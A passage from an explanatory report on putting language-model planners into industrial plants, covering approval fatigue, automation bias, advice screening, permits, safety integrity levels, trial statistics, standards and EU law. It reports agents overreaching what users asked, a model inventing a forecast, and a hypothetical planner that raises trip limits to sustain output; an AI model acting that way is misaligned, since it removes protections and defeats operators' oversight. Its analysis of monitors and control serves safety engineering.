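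A clearer display can also make people overconfident. In their last study, with 12 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident than before that the agent was right. Some defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's process had looked reasonable.

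An approval should apply only to the exact command the person saw, so that any later change needs a new approval. The plant should also store the decision together with the evidence the person saw. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log may record the decision without this evidence, and then nobody can tell afterwards whether the mistake was visible.

### Too many requests and too many alarms

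People who get too many requests stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not its effect. The equivalent in a plant would be a prompt that reads "write 1 to register 40012". Gates add to the number of requests, since the stricter gate in the Harbin study sent a quarter of its runs to people.

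Turan simulated this fatigue. In the model, a reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C reviews, and reliability then falls by two percentage points per review to a floor of 20%:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far. With C = 25, the reviewer catches only 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews. Sending all 125 commands for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of commands let 42% through. Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people. The simulation also gives the reviewer no breaks.

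Control rooms had the same difficulty with alarms long before language models. In an alarm flood, one fault sets off so many alarms that the operator can't pick out the important one. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault caused an alarm flood, and the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. People whose alarms were ranked by importance made fewer errors than the others (p = 0.034), although about as many alarms went off in both groups. Ranking made no difference to errors in two quieter scenarios. The researchers ran dozens of such comparisons, so a single result at p = 0.034 is only moderate evidence.

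### Trusting advice too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Aviation researchers documented it with older automatic systems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it persists with AI. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Effort also matters in a control room, where approving an action takes one click but refusing it may require a phone call and a written reason.

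Experts doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified four studies that found no automation bias, all of which tested specialists on tasks from their own field. Most of the studies that did find it used online workers with no stake in the answer, or experts on unfamiliar tasks. People can also trust advice too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at the US Military Academy at West Point made identifications with advice from an AI system. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

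Experienced operators might therefore do better than the volunteers in the approval experiments. None of these studies included working plant operators approving an agent's commands, so how often operators would miss errors is unknown.

### Screening advice before staff read it

One way to spare approvers is to discard bad advice first. *ADMITBench*, published in August 2026 by the company Refiant and Imperial College London, specifies how code could do this. A recommendation must pass five tests:

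- Record: every required field is present and refers to something in the plant's description.
- Evidence: the readings are available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
- Hazard: the advice recognises the danger well enough to justify the action.
- Admissibility: the agent has the authority, the procedure permits the step, and the advice covers whether the step can be undone and how to recover.
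- Consequence: a simulation or a fixed rule predicts no unacceptable result within a set period.

The framework rules out advice that fails even one test, because a weighted average alone could still give that advice a high score. Authority and procedure count for 20% of the score for eligible advice, so a recommendation with zero in that category and full marks elsewhere would average 0.80.

The framework also sets three levels of authority, similar to the permission settings of the Eramet system. An agent's authority can shrink during an incident, for instance when a sensor becomes unreliable, but a model cannot expand it by arguing that the situation requires it. The framework accepts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as valid answers, and in one distillation-column case "escalate" is the only acceptable one.

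The white paper reports no results for language models and lists evaluating them as a next step. So far it provides two plant descriptions, for a reactor and a distillation column, both written within the same project. The evidence test could catch the swapped pumps if the plant's description linked every vibration reading to the sensor that produced it.

*An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026), an IBM study from November, tests an agent that gives the kind of advice staff would have to judge. The agent writes and runs short programs to answer questions about chillers, such as which repairs to group together. On 36 requests, without extra rounds of self-correction, it completed 72% with Granite 3.1 8B and 56% with Mistral Large, both older models. Most failures were programming errors that produced no usable answer,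 which any reader would notice. In another test, Mistral Large had to work without the prepared analysis functions. It made up a grouping of repairs, and when it got detailed instructions for forecasting the next work order, it made up a forecast.

The prepared forecasting function, a statistical model of past orders, correctly predicted the type of the next order 29.4% of the time for one chiller and 65.4% for another. Always guessing the most common type would probably have done about as well, since that type made up 30.4% of the first chiller's orders and 68.3% of the second's. A manager who saw only "predicted next job: routine maintenance" could not tell that the forecast was probably about as reliable as that guess.

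The system only makes recommendations. Facility managers and engineers decide whether to act on them, and Zhou and Patel did not test how good those decisions are.

### Permits and padlocks

Maintenance crews already have a system for dividing authority. A permit-to-work is a signed document that allows named people to do a stated job on stated equipment for a limited time. Job titles vary between sites, but different people usually make the key decisions, so whoever wants the equipment back in service can't declare it safe to open. The person responsible for the area issues the permit. A qualified person isolates the equipment and confirms that it is de-energized. The crew leader accepts the permit and its conditions, and each technician fits a padlock that only they can unlock. When the work is done, the crew removes its locks and hands the equipment back, and the issuer inspects it and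 cancels the permit.

An agent could do much of the paperwork without holding any of this authority:

| Stage | What an agent could prepare | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A draft isolation list, and a search for other permits that conflict with it | Checking the list against the drawings and the pump itself |
| Isolation | A display of breaker and valve positions | Fitting the locks, releasing the pressure, trying the start button |
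| Issue | A completed form with known hazards | Signing and accepting the permit |
| Return to service | A list of locks still fitted and tests still missing | Removing one's own lock, inspecting the pump, cancelling the permit |

A valve that an agent has closed by command does not count as isolated, because another command can open it. A padlock on the valve prevents this, whatever the planner does next.

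Lockout protects the technician much better than it protects the plant. The procedure confirms that the pump in front of the crew is isolated, but not that it needs the repair. With the swapped tags, the crew would lock out pump 4, confirm that it won't start and open it safely, while worn pump 3 kept running alone. A technician who held a vibration meter to both pumps before signing would discover the mistake in a minute or two.

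### Fewer requests or better ones

One argument for asking for approval less often is that attention is limited. A person who answers five hundred requests a day can't read the sensor trends behind each one, as they could with five. Well-placed checks can also save time. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes. Checks at calculated points during the task cut the total time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. However, the study compared a few checks with one, so it doesn't show that a few are better than many.

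However, people do not necessarily check requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise the same simulated day of 18 actions by a personal assistant. Seven of the actions were overreaching, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, a model let harmless actions through and left people with ten requests, including all seven overreaching ones, of which they approved 46.1%. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and mostly chose "ask me". They saw 10.9 requests on average and approved 66.8% of the overreaching ones that reached them. Eighteen requests are too few to tire people, so the experiment is weak evidence about a long shift. Yan also added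 people to the third group after random assignment had ended.

Operators also lose practice. In the 1980s Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, argued that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the automation but takes away the experience they need when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities oversight requires. Reducing the number of approvals would give operators even less practice.

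There is stronger evidence for giving approvers better information than for sending them fewer requests. Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of better information in people, while the main support for fewer requests is a simulation that assumes fatigue. A plant can do both. For the pump job, a person could approve the plan once, with both vibration trends on the screen, and again just before the drain opens, with fresh valve positions. Fixed code would check the steps in between.

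A plant could test its approvers by inserting wrong requests, such as one with a swapped tag, into training simulator sessions and counting how many they approve. It would have to space the wrong requests irregularly among correct ones, because a person who has just caught one error is unusually alert for the next.

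## What do safety standards and regulators require?

Process plants developed a method for deciding how far to trust a protective device long before anyone proposed a language-model planner, and that method is now an international standard. Safety documents differ in legal force. An EU regulation is law, and a manufacturer cannot legally sell a machine in the EU if it ignores the regulation. A standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires it, though inspectors often judge good practice by the leading standards. Guidance from a government agency is advice that a company may choose not to follow.

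### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working when needed, such as a trip that cuts the feed when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes it as a basic standard for all kinds of industry that covers hardware and software and treats failure probabilistically. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries.

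Engineers estimate how often a hazard would cause harm without the protective function and compare that with the rate they can tolerate. The gap determines the safety integrity level (SIL) that the function must reach:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
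| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies to functions that a plant needs at most once a year, and the right-hand column to those it needs more often or all the time.

IEC 61508 requires more than a low failure rate for a safety integrity level. Software doesn't wear out as a valve does. Its faults are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause and only a change to the design or the procedures removes them. The standard therefore also prescribes how engineers specify, write, review and test safety software. Nobody writes a language model from a specification, so most of those methods can't be applied to one.

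### Why the layers must be independent

In an invented example, a control fault drives up the pressure in a vessel once in ten years. An alarm then alerts the operator, who fails to stop the rise one time in ten. The safety instrumented system fails 0.5% of the time, which is within SIL 2. The vessel ruptures only if both protections fail:

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 per year

That is once in 20,000 years, but the multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently. IEC 61511 therefore requires engineers to keep the safety instrumented system separate enough from the ordinary control system that a fault in one does not disable the other. If the control system does not itself meet the standard, engineers may credit it with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and they may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years.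 A planner that sends setpoints to the control system belongs with that system rather than with the safety instrumented system.

Suppose the planner can also change the alarm and trip limits. To increase output, it raises the pressure setpoint, and it raises both limits so that they don't interrupt production. This single mistake causes the high pressure and removes both protections against it. Even if the planner did this only once in a thousand years, it would rupture the vessel 20 times as often as the original fault does.

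A maintenance planner can weaken a safety system without any connection to it. Some faults in a trip valve stay hidden until somebody tests it. If such faults arise at a rate λ and crews test the valve at intervals of T, its average chance of failing when needed is roughly:

P(failure when needed) ≈ λT / 2

A valve that develops one hidden fault per hundred years on average and is tested yearly has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.5%. If the planner postpones the work order for the test by a year because the crew is busy, the probability rises to 1%, and the valve drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The planner could do similar damage by closing a calibration work order while the technician's bypass is still in place. Test dates and bypasses therefore need the same protection from the planner as the trip limits.

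### How many clean runs are enough

If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A single failure raises the number of trials by more than half:

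| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The 60 clean runs in the simulated mixing plant therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 5%, if the trials were representative and independent. The runs repeated five faults and a fault-free case about ten times each. The sample size for judging how the planner would handle a new kind of fault is therefore closer to five than to 60, and five clean trials rule out only failure rates above 45%.

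A plant that gives its planner one job a day would have to run for ten months without a failure to show that fewer than 1% of jobs fail, and for more than eight years to show that fewer than 0.1% do. For equipment in constant use, showing by testing alone that a function meets even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes measures such as the rate of unsafe actions and whether an operator can interrupt the agent. It presents them as evidence for a functional-safety analysis and states that the framework is not a safety standard. An unsafe-action rate of zero is of little use in such an analysis unless the number of trials is also reported.

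No planner stays the same for eight years. Changing the model, prompt or tool settings creates a different system, and the bound applies only to the old one. Even a small change can have a large effect. For example, switching off parallel tool calls ended gpt-4.1's errors on the welding tasks. An equally small change could do harm, and only new trials would reveal it.

The old trials still have some value because engineers can replay the hardest ones on the new model. But they cannot add 3,000 runs of the old model without a failure to 60 of the new one and report 3,060. Replayed tests are also weaker evidence if the engineers adjusted the prompt until the model passed, because the tests are then no longer an independent sample. A company that rents its model from a provider should fix the version by contract, or the model may change and the evidence no longer apply without anyone at the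 plant noticing.

### AI in safety functions

The main international document on this subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report, which informs engineers but sets no requirements. India adopted the text unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI, and some forbid it. It offers a way to classify each use of AI by the role that the AI plays:

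- Level A: the AI works inside the safety function, either making its decisions or supporting them, for example with diagnostics.
- Level B: engineers use the AI only while they develop the safety function.
- Level C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- Level D: the AI is outside, and segregation and control of its behaviour prevent any effect.

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, which exist. For class III, no adequate methods were known when the report came out. Deep learning models mostly fall into class II or III, and a large language model fits class III best, though the report does not assign it a class. For class III technology, the report identifies no sufficient set of methods at levels A, B or C, so only level D remains.

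Level D is hard to claim for a planner that moves setpoints, because the planner can change how often a safety system has to act. The report gives an AI technique with that effect as an example of level C. Suppose the trip on the invented vessel fails 0.5% of the time. If it has to act once in ten years, it lets an accident through once in 2,000 years. If the planner runs the process closer to its limits and the trip has to act every year, the figure becomes once in 200 years, even though the trip itself is unchanged. A company that claims level D therefore needs fixed limits outside the planner that keep the process away from its trip points.

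TR 5469 prefers a system that tolerates AI failures to one that relies on improving the AI. It describes conventional back-up controllers, supervisors that confine the AI to a safe range, and redundant models whose outputs are combined by voting. It also warns that simple output limits can be so tight that the AI just imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. For simulated tests, engineers have to show that the simulator suits the purpose, can reveal faults, contains no errors of its own and matches reality closely enough, and this work offsets some of the time that simulation saves.

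Car engineers have turned this preference into a plan for certification. The safety case in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) assumes that the AI may fail without warning and relies on a separate monitor to detect the failure and bring the vehicle to a safe state. It covers only failures that the monitor can detect.

The British standards catalogue still listed ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), as current in August 2026. Its successor, the TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. Engineers are to use part 1 together with the existing functional safety standards, according to its project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN. Part 3, which gives examples, had not been published by spring 2026. The comment period on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems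 — Part 3*, closed on 11 April. Even after publication, a technical specification binds only those who adopt it.

### Advice from the cybersecurity agencies

On 3 December 2025 the NSA (2025) announced joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart, and partners that include agencies from five other countries. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers the use of AI in the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because it can invent plausible falsehoods and may not be reliable enough.

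"Safety" in the guidance always means functional safety, so the sentence does not rule out a planner that drafts work orders. The agencies expect predictive models to work near the equipment and language models to stay mostly in business networks, on data exported from the plant. Several of their recommendations concern planners directly:

- Limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it.
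- Build in a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control, and set the thresholds for doing so in advance.
- Push data out of the control network, so that the AI has no permanent route into it.
- Train staff to check the AI's output against other sources, such as a vibration sensor.
- Log the AI's actions under an identity of its own, separate from those of users and machines.

A planner that only reads exported data can satisfy all of these recommendations, but one that sends commands needs a route into the control network, which works against the third. Following the fourth would have exposed the swapped pumps.

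The guidance gives no acceptable failure rate or number of trials. Its worked example, an AI system that predicts generator failures, also understates the risk. The example mentions only that a wrong prediction could lead to early replacement of equipment, and omits the risk that the system fails to predict a real failure. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that all actions under the guidance are voluntary.

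### European law

The EU has binding rules, but most of those specific to AI do not apply yet. The AI Act, its general law on AI, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain products or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In July 2026, Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the Act's timetable. In the adopted text, the Council of the EU (2026) says this was because standards and national authorities were late to be put in place.

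The same regulation moves machinery out of the AI Act's main regime to avoid overlapping rules. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, becomes the main law for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Commission must add requirements to it that reflect those in the AI Act, including those on risk management, logging and human oversight.

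| Planner's role | Main EU rules | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts work orders and has no safety function | Probably no high-risk duties; ordinary workplace safety law | Already in force |
| Safety component of a machine | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| | AI requirements added to that regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | AI Act's high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |

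For up to a year and a half, machines will therefore be subject to the Machinery Regulation without the additional AI requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, notes that the regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply in full during that time. For control systems that change their own behaviour, these requirements already prohibit changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard. Manufacturers may also use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance until equivalent ones exist for machinery. The protection added by the AI requirements will depend on how the Commission writes them.

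The law mainly regulates manufacturers, but a plant is more likely to connect a planner to machines it already owns. Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard that requires new protective measures. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties. A plant that gives a planner write access to an old press could therefore take on those duties.

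The AI Act exempts most water and energy supply systems that are on the market before the Act starts to apply, until their design changes significantly. The adopted text leaves unclear whether replacing the language model behind an unchanged interface counts as a significant design change, but the trial statistics are a reason to treat it as one.

### A probabilistic safety case in layers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that such a case for a language-model agent needs three layers, because the facts that each layer has to check become available at different times:

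1. The user layer checks the plan against the request, the rules and the user's authority before the system reads any sensor.
2. The operational layer reads the sensors and decides whether current conditions are among those for which the system has approval, and how much autonomy they permit.
3. The functional layer monitors and corrects the action while it happens.

Each layer has a contract: if its assumption holds, it delivers its guarantee with a stated probability. The guarantee of the user layer is the assumption of the operational layer, whose guarantee is in turn the assumption of the functional layer. The chance that all three guarantees hold is then:

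P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

U, O and F stand for the three guarantees. If engineers know only the separate probabilities, the probability that all three guarantees hold is at least P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2. Three layers at 99% each give at least 97%, whether or not their failures are independent. This is useful for a plant because different teams can use different methods, such as a rule checker for the plan and control theory for the valve, and still combine their results into one figure.

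The paper is a position paper without an experiment, and one of its formulas is wrong. The formula raises the lower bound on the probability that the system is safe by adding the chances that each pair of layers fails together, but it omits the chance that all three do. Suppose each layer fails 1% of the time and all three always fail together. The system is then safe 99% of the time, but the formula gives 100%. The omission matters most for common-cause errors, which make layers fail together.

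Each layer covers a different danger and none backs up another, so the system is unsafe if any one of them fails. That is why Bensalem and colleagues can say that correlated failures make their estimates too cautious. When several checks target the same mistake, correlation instead makes the estimate too optimistic. A company that confused the two cases could claim that its system is far safer than it is.

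The proposed sequence works poorly for maintenance. If a user asks for repairs to whichever pump is failing, the user layer cannot confirm that the plan matches the request, because it has to do so before it has any sensor data. The operational layer has the vibration readings, but it checks the conditions rather than the choice of pump.

Bensalem and colleagues identify further problems themselves. The steps of an agent's run depend on one another, so the usual statistics for independent trials do not apply. A model shared by several layers can make them fail together. The framework also covers only a single agent, so a planner with sub-agents is outside its scope for now. They call extending it to teams the most urgent addition.

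Testing the layers separately also takes more trials. To show that a three-layer system is 99% safe, separate tests must show that each layer fails in at most 1 in 300 trials. Having 95% confidence in all three results together takes about 1,230 failure-free trials per layer, compared with 299 for the system as a whole.

The layered case is most useful where engineers can prove a layer's guarantee for every possible plan, so that the layer needs no trials. For example, a proof about a gate in fixed code still holds when the language model changes. Bensalem and colleagues accept that, after such a change, engineers must use new runs to re-estimate the probabilities that depend on which plans the planner writes.
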